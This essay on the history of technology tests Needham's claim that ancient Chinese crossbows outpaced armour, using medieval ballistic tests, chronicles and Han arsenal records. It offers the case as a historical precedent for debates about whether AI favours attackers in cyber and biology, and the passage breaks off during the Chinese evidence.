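# The crossbow and armour as a precedent for AI-enabled attack in cyber and biology

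## Needham's claim and the idea of an offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully, compared with defending successfully, in a given setting. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. People who study artificial intelligence have since borrowed it for a newer worry, that AI will help those who break into computers, or who might release a disease, more than it helps those trying to stop them. Observing AI's effects will settle part of this question. Historical cases may help with the rest if they are similar enough, and the crossbow of ancient China is one of the more interesting candidates.

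Writers usually attribute the case to Joseph Needham (1900–1995), the British historian of Chinese science. They credit him with the view that crossbows in ancient China improved faster than armour, until a bolt could kill a man more or less regardless of what he wore. They also credit him with the political claim that lords could not rule commoners by force alone, since a commoner with a crossbow could kill a lord.

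The two halves of Needham's claim need different evidence. Bows, bolts and surviving armour can largely settle the first. The second could be wrong even if the first is right, because it also requires that commoners had crossbows, knew how to use them and could get within range of a lord. Evidence that rulers kept the weapon for their own troops would count against it.

### Needham and the source of the claim

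Needham was a biochemist before he became a historian. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Joseph Needham*, he was inspired to learn Chinese by three Chinese biochemists who came to Cambridge in the mid-1930s. In 1942 he went to Chungking, the wartime capital, as scientific counsellor to the Nationalist government, and he came home wanting to write a history of science in China. *China, the West, and World History* (Finlay 2000) describes how a planned book of some 700 pages grew into *Science and Civilisation in China*, a series whose first volume came out in 1954 and which other scholars have continued since Needham's death.

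Needham explained the purpose of the series in *Science and Society in East and West*, an essay he revised for one of the last volumes. He had first asked why modern science developed in Europe and not in China. Later he also asked why China had for many centuries been better than Europe at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. He thought the answers lay mainly in the social, intellectual and economic structures of the two civilisations, so his history of pumps, ships and harnesses also led him to form views about lords and commoners.

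The first text to check for the crossbow argument is "Science and Society in Ancient China", a lecture that Needham gave in London in 1947 and reprinted in *The Grand Titration* (1969). An unsigned blog summary of the lecture, *Joseph Needham (1900-1995) On Chinese Science, Culture and History* (2017), reports his remark that ancient China had few slaves. It suggests that this was partly due to efficient farming, including a breast-strap harness that let a horse pull harder than the throat harness of the ancient West. This reasoning uses equipment to help explain a social arrangement, much as the claim about the crossbow and lords does. The summary does not mention the crossbow, but it is short and could easily have left it out. The other obvious text to check is the volume on missiles and sieges that Needham wrote with Robin Yates, a historian of Chinese warfare. The University of Washington's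 *Further Reading for Military Technology* lists it under 1994.

A stronger version of the claim circulates without reference to either text. According to one popular reference account of Chinese armour, crossbows outpaced any progress in armour, and commoners or peasants commonly killed lords with a well-aimed bolt. The account names no lord who died this way and gives no count. Evidence about penetration supports the claim that a bolt could kill a lord, but not the claim that commoners often shot lords. The stronger version should not be attributed to Needham unless someone can trace it to a specific page of his work.

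### What Needham wrote about force

Needham did think that Chinese government relied less on open force than European government did. In *The Past in China's Present* (1965), a Far East Reporter pamphlet reprinting one of his essays, he recalls a conversation with Sir Frederick Eggleston, the Australian minister, in a village teahouse in Szechuan in about 1943. Eggleston said the place looked so medieval that a knight and his men-at-arms might ride down the street. Needham replied that it would have been a cultured person in a litter, without armour and with a poorly equipped escort, and that this magistrate would have ruled by the prestige of literary culture, "not by open dominance and force". He adds that force was still the ultimate sanction, as in every society.

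Needham gives two explanations for the magistrate's position, and neither involves weapons, although the position itself sounds like the second half of the crossbow claim. He first attributes it to the lack of an independent aristocracy. The emperor's relatives were almost the only aristocrats, and emperors kept them out of the bureaucracy and away from military command. Chinese values also ranked the soldier low. In *Science and Society in East and West* he adds an economic reason. The state's most important work was flood control, irrigation and the canals that carried tax grain, so people usually respected a town's civil governor more than its garrison commander, even though every town was a fortified city.

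The dates are also a problem for the crossbow claim. Needham's magistrate belongs to the unified empire, which began in 221 BC. The lords in the claim fit better in the centuries before that, when rival states fought one another and a hereditary nobility still had some power. Anyone who uses the crossbow to explain the magistrate has to show how a balance of weapons in the earlier period shaped a civil service in the later one. It may have done so, but bureaucracy explains the magistrate well enough without it.

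Needham argued elsewhere, mostly about Europe, that weapons shaped social orders. In Finlay's summary, he held that the stirrup came west from China and made the armoured knight possible, which brought feudalism, and that feudalism ended when kings used cannon to break the nobles' castles. He tended to think that the inventions which overturned Europe's social order left China's imperial order standing. A crossbow that limited the power of Chinese lords would therefore be something of an exception in his scheme, though its early date might explain why.

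### How far to trust the large generalisations

Finlay calls the series an extraordinary achievement but is much more critical of the history that Needham built around it. He thinks this history contains "countless unsupported assertions" and treats China and the West as opposites, with most of the virtues on one side.

Finlay's main example is Needham's account of the admiral Zheng He, who led seven Chinese fleets into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, with some 26,000 troops aboard. Needham described the troops' duties as mainly ceremonial and the voyages as peaceful, partly scientific visits. Finlay argues that the troops were an expeditionary force, there to carry out the emperor's will. Needham's account hardly mentions that emperor, who had taken the throne in a civil war, led five campaigns against the Mongols and sent more than 200,000 men into Vietnam. If Finlay is right, Needham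 underrated the part that force played in Chinese government, and he could have made the same mistake in the political half of his crossbow claim.

Finlay also complains that Needham would put forward a sweeping idea as provisional, promise to argue it properly later, and then keep building on it, in some cases for almost four decades. He adds that Needham took little interest in change over time. A statement about crossbows and armour "in ancient China" covers several centuries in which both were changing, so a claim that one improved "faster" has to specify the dates being compared. Zhong (2023), in *Stagnation and Degeneration in the History of Science and Technology*, uses the crossbow as a leading example of a Chinese military technology that reached a high level, stalled and then declined.

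Finlay's criticism is a reason to doubt the inference from military equipment to society, but it doesn't address whether bolts went through armour. He mentions the crossbow only in a list of Chinese inventions. Duncanson had earlier doubted the same inference in *Rare old China*, a review of *The Grand Titration*, which agreed that intellectual movements have social causes, "but multiple ones, not simple ones". Rulers' preference for persuasion could also have multiple causes. They need taxes, labour and soldiers, and would have reasons to seek consent even if nobody had ever invented the crossbow.

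### The unpublished volume on armour

The technical half of the claim has a separate problem, because Needham's project published a study of the crossbow but, for decades at least, no matching study of armour. The Needham Research Institute's *Military technology 2b* (2005) lists his crossbow files, which run from March 1949 to December 1980, and the study of the crossbow was published in the 1994 volume. Another scholar, Lo Jung-Pang, was responsible for armour, and he spent the winter of 1969–70 in Cambridge working on it and on other military topics. The catalogue entry for his section, the Needham Research Institute's *Military technology* (2005), covers papers from 1970 to 1989. It records that the volume "has not been published" and that Yates was still writing it.

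In November 2005, about 35 years after Lo's winter in Cambridge, the series still had no volume on armour. Needham's claim compares how fast the crossbow and armour improved, but a reader of the series could follow only the crossbow in detail, and could easily come away thinking that it had improved much faster. The missing volume doesn't make the claim false, and other people have studied Chinese armour.

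### Beating armour and favouring attack

A crossbow is a short, stiff bow fixed across the end of a wooden stock. The shooter pulls the string back until a catch holds it, lays a short arrow called a bolt in front of the string, aims, and pulls a trigger to release it. An archer with an ordinary bow has to hold the string back while aiming. Because a crossbow's catch holds the string instead, the shooter can take time to aim, and can use the back and legs to draw a bow with a much higher draw weight, which is the force needed to pull the string to its full draw. The catch and trigger have to be strong and precise. The historian Patricia Buckley Ebrey, whose text is reprinted in Facts and Details' *Medieval Chinese Warfare and Military Technology*, explains that the Chinese could not make crossbows until their bronze-working was good enough to produce accurate triggers. She adds that the weapon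 could pierce several layers of iron armour.

Suppose that a crossbow could pierce armour. This answers only the narrow question of whether a given weapon defeats a given protection, which one can call the weapon-against-armour contest. One could test it in a field with a crossbow and a suit of armour on a stand. The offence-defence balance is a different matter, because the same weapon can help either attackers or defenders. When a crossbowman on a city wall shoots an armoured soldier climbing a ladder towards him, the bolt pierces the armour and the city is a little safer. A besieger could use the same crossbow to shoot armoured defenders off the parapet so that others can climb. The bolt again pierces the armour, but this time it helps the attack.

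The wall is a realistic example, because by Ebrey's account Chinese campaigns consisted mainly of attacking and defending walled cities, and commanders there valued the crossbow for its volleys. It is also not always obvious which side is attacking. The first recorded use of crossbows in Chinese warfare, according to the World History Encyclopedia's *Crossbows in Ancient Chinese Warfare*, was at Ma Ling in 341 BC, where the army of the state of Qi routed that of Wei. In the traditional story, Qi was the attacker in the campaign because it had marched into Wei's territory, but in the battle its crossbowmen lay in ambush and waited for the Wei army to come to them. Whether the crossbow favoured attack at Ma Ling therefore depends on whether one considers the campaign or the battle, which is why the definition of the balance includes the words "in a given setting".

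Needham's claim has the same ambiguity. If a peasant shoots a passing lord, the peasant is the attacker and the lord's armour is the defence that failed. If the lord has come with armed men to seize grain, he is the attacker, and the crossbow makes the village dangerous to rob. The political half of the claim, that lords could not rule by force alone, is mostly about the second kind of encounter. Read that way, the claim describes a weapon that helped people defend themselves against their rulers by defeating armour. Anyone who cites the Chinese crossbow as an example of attackers pulling ahead of defenders needs to specify which encounter they mean.

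The offence-defence balance describes how hard or expensive it is for each side to succeed, not which side will win. Even when the balance favours attack, a rich defender can hold out against a cheap form of attack for a long time, though doing so is expensive.

### What to ask of each case

Four questions help in comparing the crossbow with anything more recent. The first is what the new capability defeats. The crossbow might have defeated only a particular kind of armour at a particular distance, not all armour, let alone all defences. An AI system might exploit only one type of software flaw, or make only one step in producing a pathogen easier.

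The political half of Needham's claim depends almost entirely on who can use the weapon. A weapon that only a state can make, or that takes years to master, changes relations between states but may do little for a peasant.

The response to a better crossbow bolt can be better armour, but it can also be a wall, a fast horse, or a law about who may keep a crossbow at home. In computing, the response is often a patch, a change to software that removes the flaw, and against a disease it may be a vaccine.

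The adaptation lag is the time between a new means of attack coming into use and an effective defence being widely in place. Inventing a defence does not end the lag, because one breastplate that stops a bolt protects only one man, and a software patch protects only the customers who install it.

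## How a crossbow bolt gets through armour, and how European armour answered

Whether a bolt gets through armour depends mainly on how much energy it carries on impact and how much the armour can absorb before a hole opens. Both can be measured in joules (J). A 100 g bolt flying at 40 metres per second carries 80 J, concentrated at a narrow point. European crossbows and armour are the easiest to study, because researchers have measured replicas of the crossbows and analysed a great deal of the surviving armour.

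### From the string to the bolt

Pulling back the string bends the bow, and the bent bow stores the work that the shooter has done. The force starts low and rises to the full draw weight, so the average force over the draw is roughly half the draw weight. Some of the stored energy never reaches the bolt, because the arms of the bow and the string also have to move. This gives a useful approximation:

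bolt energy ≈ ½ × draw force × draw length × efficiency

The draw length is the distance the string travels, and the efficiency is the share of the stored energy that ends up in the bolt.

A crossbow of the Han dynasty (206 BC to AD 220) could have a draw weight of 76 kg, or about 745 newtons. If the string travels 0.45 m, the bow stores ½ × 745 × 0.45, or about 168 J. The 0.45 m is an assumption, and so is any figure for efficiency, the share of the stored energy that goes into the bolt. The bolt would leave with 84 J at 50% efficiency and 117 J at 70%.

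The heavy steel crossbows of late medieval Europe had much higher draw weights but much shorter draws. In *960lbs crossbow vs 150lbs crossbow* (Tod's Workshop, 2021), the English maker Tod Cutler tested a replica with a draw weight of 435 kg, or about 4,270 newtons. If its string travels 0.15 m, which members of the arms forum myArmoury treat as typical for replicas, the bow stores about 320 J. At the efficiencies assumed for the Han crossbow, the bolt would leave with 160 to 224 J. Cutler measured only 104 J with a 67 g bolt and 117 J with a 90 g bolt, which implies an efficiency of about a third.

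A forum reply to Tod attributes the loss to the inertia of the steel bow. The bow has to accelerate its own heavy arms as well as the bolt, which limits the bolt's speed however light it is. In the same test, a modern crossbow with a draw weight of only 68 kg gave its bolt 139 J. Medieval-style arrows, shot at the speeds that a 160 lb (73 kg) longbow would give them, carried 127 to 137 J.

Draw weight alone is a poor guide to how hard a crossbow hit. If the assumed figures for the Han crossbow are about right, it hit as hard as a European crossbow with nearly six times its draw weight.

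The replicas might be weaker than the originals. Cutler has said on myArmoury that his steel bows seem weaker than medieval sources suggest they should be. He would accept that they fall 10, 20 or 30% short of what an experienced medieval master could make, but not 50%. A 30% shortfall would put a medieval equivalent of his 435 kg crossbow at about 167 J.

Bows made of horn and sinew do better. Another forum member reports testing one with a draw weight of 1,200 lb (544 kg) and a measured draw of 190 mm, which shot an 81 g bolt at 69 metres per second, or about 195 J. A much larger one, 1.5 m across, reached 433 J and 488 J with very heavy bolts of 260 g and 348 g. A weapon of that size was probably more practical for defending a wall than for use in the field.

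Some published figures for crossbow energy look too high. Alan Williams is the leading authority on the metal of medieval armour, but his *The manufacture of armour in Medieval Europe* gives 192 J for a crossbow with a draw weight of only 41 kg. That can't be right, because even with no energy losses the string would have to travel nearly a metre. The speed came from a modern target bolt, and Williams seems to have combined it with the weight of a heavier one. His general range of 100 to 200 J for medieval crossbows still fits Cutler's steel replica and the smaller horn-and-sinew bow, which is near the top of that range, but the 1.5 m bow delivered more than twice his maximum.

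A bolt, which is shorter and fatter than an arrow, also loses speed faster in flight. Williams estimates that a bolt might lose about half its energy over 50 m, and an arrow about a quarter. On that estimate, Cutler's 117 J bolt would arrive at 50 m with around 60 J.

### From the bolt to the hole

The point of a crossbow bolt gets through mail by entering a ring and forcing it open, and then has to get through the padding underneath. Plate has no opening, so the point has to make a hole and then push enough metal aside for the head to follow.

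Williams used an instrumented rig at Reading University to drive simulated weapons into samples of armour at known energies. His simulated arrowhead was a bodkin, a narrow spike. At 100 J it made a hole in the quilted jacket behind a piece of modern mail. At 120 J it opened two links, bent three more, went through the jacket and left a 35 mm dent in the material standing in for flesh. A piece of fifteenth-century mail also failed at 120 J. A blade needed 170 J to defeat the fifteenth-century mail, because its edge spread the energy over a larger area.

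The 120 J figure for mail may be too low, because the old piece was a gusset, a small panel that covered a gap in plate armour, and the rings of a full mail shirt may have been heavier. It may also be too high, because a reader of ACOUP's *Collections*, a historian's blog series, argues that Williams put much thicker padding behind the mail than most knights wore under it. These errors would partly cancel out, though nobody knows by how much.

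The figures for plate come from Williams's book *The Knight and the Blast Furnace*. Nieminen (2012), in *Weapons versus plate armour*, transcribed them for a forum discussion. An arrowhead hitting mild steel squarely needs 55 J to get through 1 mm and 175 J to get through 2 mm. Doubling the thickness doubles the weight but roughly triples the energy required. With padding, which adds about 50 J, 1 mm of mild steel is slightly worse by this measure than mail over a quilted jacket.

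Medieval metal varied much more than modern mild steel. Smiths heated iron ore with charcoal in furnaces that did not melt the iron, so it came out as a lump full of slag, the glassy waste from the ore. Slag makes a plate brittle in the direction from which a bolt strikes, and Williams found a close correlation between slag content and toughness in his tests. Steel, which is iron with a little carbon in it, tended to contain less slag because the carbon reacted with iron oxide in the slag and reduced the slag's volume. Steel was also harder, and an armourer willing to risk the extra step could harden it further by heating and quenching it.

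Williams expressed these differences as multiples of mild steel's resistance: 0.5 for poor iron, 0.75 for low-carbon steel, 1.1 for medium-carbon steel and 1.5 for hardened steel. Hardened steel therefore resists three times as well as poor iron of the same thickness. Will's Commonplace Book's *Arrows vs Armor, ca 1400* (2006) applies these figures to a plate 1.25 mm thick, roughly the thickness of the thinner helmet sides and thigh plates of the period. Piercing that plate takes about 120 J if it is hardened steel and about 40 J if it is poor iron. A fairly weak longbow could pierce the iron plate, but even a strong one at close range might fail against the hardened steel.

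The table compares these energies. The weapon figures are energies at launch. The armour figures are for a square hit, and those for plate exclude padding.

| Weapon or armour | Joules delivered, or needed by an arrowhead | Joules needed by a bullet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han crossbow, 76 kg draw | 84–117 | – | Calculated, with assumed draw length and efficiency |
| Steel crossbow, 435 kg draw | 104–117 | – | Measured by Tod's Workshop |
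| Arrows at 160 lb longbow speeds | 127–137 | – | Measured by Tod's Workshop |
| Horn-and-sinew crossbow, 544 kg draw | 195 | – | Calculated from a measured speed on myArmoury |
| Fifteenth-century handgun | 500–1,000 | – | Estimated by Williams |
| Musket | 2,000–3,000 | – | Nieminen |
| Fifteenth-century mail over a quilted jacket | 120 | 400 | Measured by Williams |
| Mild steel, 1 mm | 55 | 450 | Williams, in Nieminen |
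| Mild steel, 2 mm | 175 | 750 | Williams, in Nieminen |
| Mild steel, 3 mm | 300 | 1,700 | Williams, in Nieminen |
| Mild steel, 4 mm | 475 | 3,400 | Williams, in Nieminen |
| Poor iron, 2 mm | 88 | 375 | Calculated from Williams's multipliers |
| Low-carbon steel, 2 mm | 131 | 563 | Calculated from Williams's multipliers |
| Medium-carbon steel, 2 mm | 193 | 825 | Calculated from Williams's multipliers |
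| Hardened steel, 2 mm | 263 | 1,125 | Calculated from Williams's multipliers |

Few bolts hit squarely, and a bolt that hits at an angle needs more energy to penetrate. *Glancing Blows and Armor Penetration* (Will's Commonplace Book, 2007) gives Williams's corrections: 1.2 times the energy at 30 degrees off the perpendicular, 1.4 times at 45 degrees and twice as much at 60 degrees. These figures are close to 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle off the perpendicular. They assume that the arrow doesn't break, but it may. In one test at 60 degrees against 1.5 mm of mild steel, the point got about 2 mm past the inner surface before it snapped and the rest of the arrow flew off, and at 70 degrees the arrow bounced off the plate.

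Armourers curved their plates, which gave the wearer some of this benefit automatically. The blog estimates that about half the frontal area of a rounded limb plate would meet an arrow at 45 degrees or more. That seems high, since the share on a simple cylinder is about 30%, although half of all hits on the cylinder would still land at 30 degrees or more.

The evidence for this is limited. Book and Sword's *How Much Does the Protection of Low-Tech Armour Vary?* (2017) says that Williams "waved his hands" over the quality of historical metal, and that there are no known tests on plates made to match the different historical grades. People who shoot at original armour usually sacrifice a few cheap pieces. Slag, thickness and hardness can also vary within one breastplate, so a single number for it is a simplification.

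Williams's definition of failure is also a problem. He counted a plate as defeated when the point went at least 40 mm through it, but in some places added 50 J for padding and in others 150 J for padding and a serious wound. Nieminen thinks the larger addition is excessive, since 30 J is enough to drive an arrow 20 to 40 cm into a pig's soft tissue. The table is precise enough to distinguish armour that takes 50 J to defeat from armour that takes 250 J, but not to show whether a particular 120 J bolt would have killed a particular man.

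### From mail to plate

The most famous description of what a crossbow could do to armour is in the *Alexiad*, by the Byzantine princess Anna Comnena. She was in her teens when the knights of the First Crusade reached Constantinople in the 1090s, and she wrote about them much later. She calls the crossbow "a devilish invention" whose bolts pass right through a shield and a heavy iron corselet, and says a bolt can pierce a bronze statue or bury itself in a city wall.

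Comnena's own story of a sea fight is less dramatic: two missiles pierce armour, but neither kills anyone. A crossbow bolt goes through the top of a Byzantine officer's helmet without touching a hair of his head. The Byzantines then hit the enemy count in the arm with a missile that goes through his shield and scale armour but only touches his side. The second missile was presumably an arrow from an ordinary bow, since Comnena says the Greeks did not know the crossbow.

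Comnena is also inconsistent about arrows. She writes that ordinary arrows bounced off the crusaders' mail, which is why her father told his archers to aim at the horses. But in her account of a skirmish outside Constantinople, her husband's arrow pierces a long shield and a mail corselet and pins the wearer's arm to his side. Her claim about city walls is implausible, but her general claim about the crossbow is plausible for mail at close range, given that mail failed at about 120 J in Williams's tests.

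Knights wore padding under their mail and carried large shields, and ACOUP takes the long use of these shields as a sign that men in mail still worried about arrows. Over the next three centuries armourers added rigid protection. Williams dates the general use of plates over mail to the thirteenth century, beginning with the knees and shins. By the middle of that century many knights also wore a coat of plates, several pieces of metal riveted together, over the mail on the chest. In the fourteenth century the plates became fewer and larger until one piece covered the chest, and by the early fifteenth century plate had replaced mail nearly everywhere it could.

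Williams names crossbows as one reason for the change. He also mentions maces, which could break a limb under flexible mail, and the sword and axe cuts that foot soldiers aimed at a rider's legs.

Cost mattered too. A knee-length mail shirt contained between 28,000 and 50,000 links and might take a modern craftsman 100 days to make. When wages rose after the Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century, mail became more expensive to make. Purchases from the German town of Iserlohn and its neighbour Soest work out at about 4.6 guilders for a mail shirt in 1388 and 4.3 guilders for a plate armour in 1437. The gap is small and the dates are half a century apart, but better protection at least no longer cost more. Armourers might well have moved to plate even if crossbows had never improved.

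Much of the delay in answering the crossbow came from ironmaking. Armourers could not have made one-piece breastplates much earlier, because they lacked the metal. A one-piece breastplate weighed between about 2.5 and 4.5 kg, but Williams estimates that a smith had to start with at least 10 kg of iron or steel, since forging wasted so much of it. Hammering small lumps together risked adding more slag. In the fourteenth century the ironmasters of Lombardy, in northern Italy, had furnaces large enough to produce big pieces of fairly clean steel.

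Even then, the better metal spread slowly. *14th c. Armor Metallurgy* (Will's Commonplace Book, 2006) tallies Williams's analyses of 48 fourteenth-century pieces. Fourteen were plain iron and 17 were low-carbon steel. Only six were fully hardened steel, at least four of them from Italy. Some well-shaped helmets for men-at-arms (heavily armoured soldiers, including knights) were still iron.

An armourer's mark seems to have helped buyers tell hardened armour from unhardened. Among the Italian pieces that Williams examined, 45 of the 72 with a mark had undergone some hardening, compared with 12 of the 44 without one.

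How long armour took to adapt depends on what counts as the defence. Plates over mail came into general use more than a century after Comnena's sea fight, and the first complete plate armours appeared about 270 years after it. The second figure relies on Tower of London records, which *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt* (DeVries, 2015) cites as evidence that complete armour existed by the late 1360s, about half a century earlier than historians had previously thought. Complete armour was still far from universal in the 1410s, when an account of the Tower's purchases lists at most 43 full suits.

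The crossbow was also changing during this time, so the lag does not measure how long armourers took to respond to one fixed threat. The surviving weapons do not clearly show the race that Blumberg describes in a popular history of the crossbow, in which heavier armour led to stronger crossbows, which led to heavier armour. Gorman, in *The Technological Development of the Bow and the Crossbow*, compared more than 200 bows and crossbows and found no clear narrative of the crossbow's development. Sixteenth-century makers of steel crossbows made a range of styles and sizes, which one would not expect if they all cared chiefly about piercing armour.

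### Firearms against plate

Handguns appeared in Europe in the fourteenth century, while armourers were still working out how to make large plates. Williams estimates that the earliest delivered around 250 J. The handguns of the Hussites, Bohemian rebels who used them widely in the early fifteenth century, delivered perhaps 500 to 1,000 J. Nieminen gives 1,200 to 2,000 J for the later arquebus. Firearms came to deliver roughly five to ten times the energy of a crossbow bolt, and muskets delivered even more.

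Armour held out better than this ratio suggests, because a round lead ball is a poor shape for piercing plate. The table's figures imply that a bullet needs between four and eight times as much energy as an arrowhead to pierce the same plate, which removes much of the firearm's advantage. A 1,000 J handgun would still get through 2 mm of mild steel at close range, but the same thickness of hardened steel might just stop it.

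Armourers responded by making armour thicker. The thickest breastplates went from about 2 mm in the fifteenth century to about 6 mm by the late sixteenth, and ACOUP mentions seventeenth-century cavalry armour of up to 8 mm, made to resist muskets. Nieminen estimates that a man would need 8 or 9 mm of iron to be safe from a musket at short range.

Such a plate could work, but it weighed about four times as much as a 2 mm plate of the same size, and nobody could wear armour that heavy over the whole body. So as firearms improved, armour could protect the heart for longer than it could protect the arms and legs.

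### How often did bolts pierce good plate?

Writers disagree about how well plate armour stopped crossbow bolts. Blumberg says that by the late fourteenth century steel crossbows negated the new plate armour in most circumstances, at the right ranges. But ACOUP says a decent steel breastplate about 2 mm thick was in practice immune to bows and crossbows except at extremely close range.

The measurements support ACOUP. Cutler's 435 kg steel crossbow delivers 117 J at best, and piercing a 2 mm plate of low-carbon steel takes about 131 J before allowing for padding, angle or distance. If we assume a better medieval maker could reach 167 J, the bolt gets through that plate at close range if it hits squarely, though not much further. The horn-and-sinew crossbow, at 195 J, is more dangerous but would also struggle against hardened steel. ACOUP also describes a test in which crossbows of 350 lb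 and 975 lb were shot at a poor-quality breastplate from very close. The bolts dented and pierced it, but none went deep enough to have wounded a wearer.

Trials with longbows have given less consistent results. DeVries notes that arrows penetrated plate very well in a 2005 trial at the British Defence Academy, but that he objected to its methods at the time. In a 2004 television test, the longbow was praised for its power after arrows went a quarter to half an inch into plate. But the armour was on a stationary wooden dummy only 25 feet away, and half an inch is not deep enough to get through much padding.

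Estimates of the bows' draw weights have also come down. The historian Robert Hardy once claimed up to 400 lb for the longbows from the *Mary Rose*, a Tudor warship. Analysts who later studied 48 of them found a range of 65 to 160 lb.

Some parts of a suit of armour were weaker than the breastplate. ACOUP cites a suit with a 1.3 mm breastplate and leg plates only 0.7 mm thick. Holes for sight and breath weakened visors, and the armpits, groin and neck were hard to cover. When many bolts were shot, some would hit these places by chance.

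A chronicle of the Castilian captain Pero Niño, summarised by a member of myArmoury, describes armour both working and failing. Its author, Niño's standard-bearer, fought in the raids on the English coast in 1405. He says that English arrows covered him and bent his armour in several places, but that it protected him well. In other fights, one missile pinned Niño's neck armour to his neck, and a crossbow bolt went through his nostrils. Although armour stopped most missiles, the English evidently did not feel safe in it, because they propped up doors in front of their line as protection against the Castilian crossbows.

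### Agincourt and what penetration decided

Even if missiles pierced good armour fairly often, they may not have won battles that way. The best-known test case is Agincourt in 1415, where an English army of mostly longbowmen defeated a French army with many armoured men-at-arms. Longbow arrows carried similar energies to crossbow bolts, so the case is relevant to both weapons.

Since *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* (1997), Kelly DeVries has argued that historians give the longbow too much credit for English victories. In his later article on Agincourt, he finds that the chronicles divide largely along national lines over how effective the arrows were. The French chronicler Jean Juvenal des Ursins wrote that arrows "scarcely harmed" the French because their armour was so good. English writers were more impressed, and one of them, a chaplain who was at the battle, wrote that the arrows pierced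 the sides and visors of French helmets.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Arrows could have pierced the visor and the sides of the helmet, which were among the thinner parts of an armour, while breastplates stopped nearly all the others. National pride may explain some of the remaining difference.

According to the French chroniclers, the arrows did most of their damage to horses. Wounded horses bolted back into the French vanguard and broke its line in many places. The men on foot crossed soft, newly sown ground in heavy armour, with their heads bowed to keep arrows out of their visors. They reached the English line tired and packed together, and the archers put down their bows and attacked them with lead-covered mallets and other hand weapons. DeVries concludes that the mud and this close fighting caused the French defeat, and that tests of arrows on steel should not override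 what the chroniclers wrote.

He is right about penetration, but his evidence doesn't show that the bow was unimportant. A weapon that can't get through the best protection can still defeat the person wearing it by attacking what it leaves exposed. Even if no arrow got through a breastplate, the archers drove horses mad and forced an army to walk with its head down. Comnena's father similarly told his men to shoot at the horses.

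European crossbows could defeat armour in fewer situations than their reputation suggests. A strong crossbow could kill a man in mail at close range, and for a century or more after the First Crusade, mail, padding and a shield were the best protection even a king could buy. Later, crossbows could still pierce thin plates and poor iron when the bolt hit squarely, but by 1400 a rich man's breastplate would stop most bolts. An ordinary soldier's armour might be made of metal only a third as strong. This counts against extending Needham's claim to Europe, because lords were the people best protected against the crossbow there.

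## Whether armour ever caught up with the crossbow in China

By about 1400 the best European armour stopped most crossbow bolts. The Chinese case is harder to judge because the evidence is mainly military advice, official lists and objects from tombs, and very little of it describes a bolt hitting a known piece of armour. Robin Yates writes in the Needham Research Institute's *Newsletter No. 16* (1998) that virtually no weapons survive from between the end of the Han dynasty in AD 220 and the middle of the nineteenth century, because people had mostly stopped putting them in graves. Historians have plenty of crossbow parts from the weapon's best period but must reconstruct much of its later history from paintings, sculpture and texts.

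### Before the empire

The crossbow spread through Chinese armies during the Warring States period (475–221 BC), when several kingdoms fought one another until Qin conquered the rest. Yates writes that it dramatically increased their firepower. Every soldier had to learn to shoot accurately and took regular tests, and an officer who missed too often could face a fine. Yates suggests that armies trained so hard partly to stop men from running away under showers of bolts. Bolts can frighten an army even if good armour stops many of them.

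By the late third century BC, workshops were making crossbows in quantity. *Crossbows and imperial craft organisation*, a study of the bronze triggers from the First Emperor's Terracotta Army, finds that the makers produced them in batches. The batches may have gone to an arsenal before equipping groups of pottery crossbowmen in particular parts of the pit. The *Six Secret Teachings*, a Warring States military treatise, recommends 6,000 crossbowmen in an army of 10,000.

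Early Chinese armour was mostly hide, including rhinoceros hide. By the middle of the fourth century BC, around the time of the battle of Ma Ling, armourers were also making lamellar armour from small plates of leather, bronze or iron laced together. World History Encyclopedia attributes the better armour and helmets to the crossbow's penetrating power, but adds that little could stop a well-aimed bolt at close range. It cites no test or recorded wound as evidence.

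The armies that relied on the crossbow kept wearing armour. Elite soldiers of the state of Wei had to march more than 40 km in a day in heavy armour while carrying a large crossbow and 50 bolts. Armour was presumably useful enough to justify its weight, but it also protected men from arrows, spears and halberds, so its use doesn't prove that it stopped bolts.

Better armour did not decide the wars either. Yates thinks the north-eastern state of Yan was ahead of Qin in ironworking, because archaeologists have found iron scale armour and an iron helmet at Yan's capital, while only one of the thousands of weapons at the First Emperor's mausoleum is iron. Qin conquered Yan anyway, and Yates thinks discipline and new battle formations may be why.

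The clearest ancient statement that crossbows beat armour dates from 169 BC, early in the Han dynasty. Chao Cuo, a minister advising the emperor on how to fight the Xiongnu, the nomads of the northern steppe, wrote that Chinese crossbows outranged the Xiongnu's short bows and that Xiongnu leather armour and wooden shields could not withstand the bolts. He was arguing for a policy and had some reason to make Chinese weapons sound good, but the statement is plausible for leather and wood. It doesn't cover the iron armour that Chinese soldiers increasingly wore, or the Chinese lords that Needham's claim is about. Chao also complained that the army had been neglecting the crossbow, so its popularity had already fallen at least once, long before the improvements in armour described below.

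### The arsenal list of 13 BC

In 1993 local people at Yinwan, in the coastal province of Jiangsu, came across a group of Han tombs. One belonged to Shi Rao, a minor official in the commandery (a large administrative district) of Donghai, and contained a wooden board with an inventory of an arsenal in 13 BC. Miho (2003), in *張家山漢墓竹簡・尹湾漢墓簡牘・敦煌懸泉漢簡等における量詞の考察*, a study of the counting words in Han documents, gives its totals as 240 kinds of equipment and 23,268,487 items. Chinese Martial Studies' *An Invaluable Inventory* (2020) translates the entries for small arms and armour, including these:

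| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Crossbows | 537,707 |
| Bows | 77,521 |
| Crossbow bolts | 11,458,424 |
| *Jia* armour | 142,701 |
| *Kai* armour | 63,324 |
| Iron lamellar armour | 587,299 |
| Helmets | 98,226 |
| Shields | 102,551 |
| Horse armour | 5,330 |

The entry for iron lamellar armour matters most here. Chinese Martial Studies translates it as "sets", which would mean that the arsenal had more suits of iron armour than crossbows. It would also have had about six of these suits for every helmet, which seems very unlikely.

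Miho's transcription of the Chinese text reads *tie jia zha*, "iron armour *zha*", where a *zha* is a single plate. A sixth-century account uses the same word in its praise of a sabre that could penetrate thirty plates. The same column of the board also lists cart wheels and leather armour, the latter by weight, at 14 *jin* (about 3.5 kg). This part of the list seems to cover spare parts and materials.

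Other evidence confirms that Han arsenals kept loose plates. 张, 梁 and colleagues (2024), in *汉长安城武库出土铠甲片与铁铤的制作工艺研究*, analysed 24 armour plates and 17 arrow tangs (the spikes that join an arrowhead to its shaft) from the arsenal in the Han capital. They conclude that workers inside the arsenal heated old tangs and hammered them into plates.

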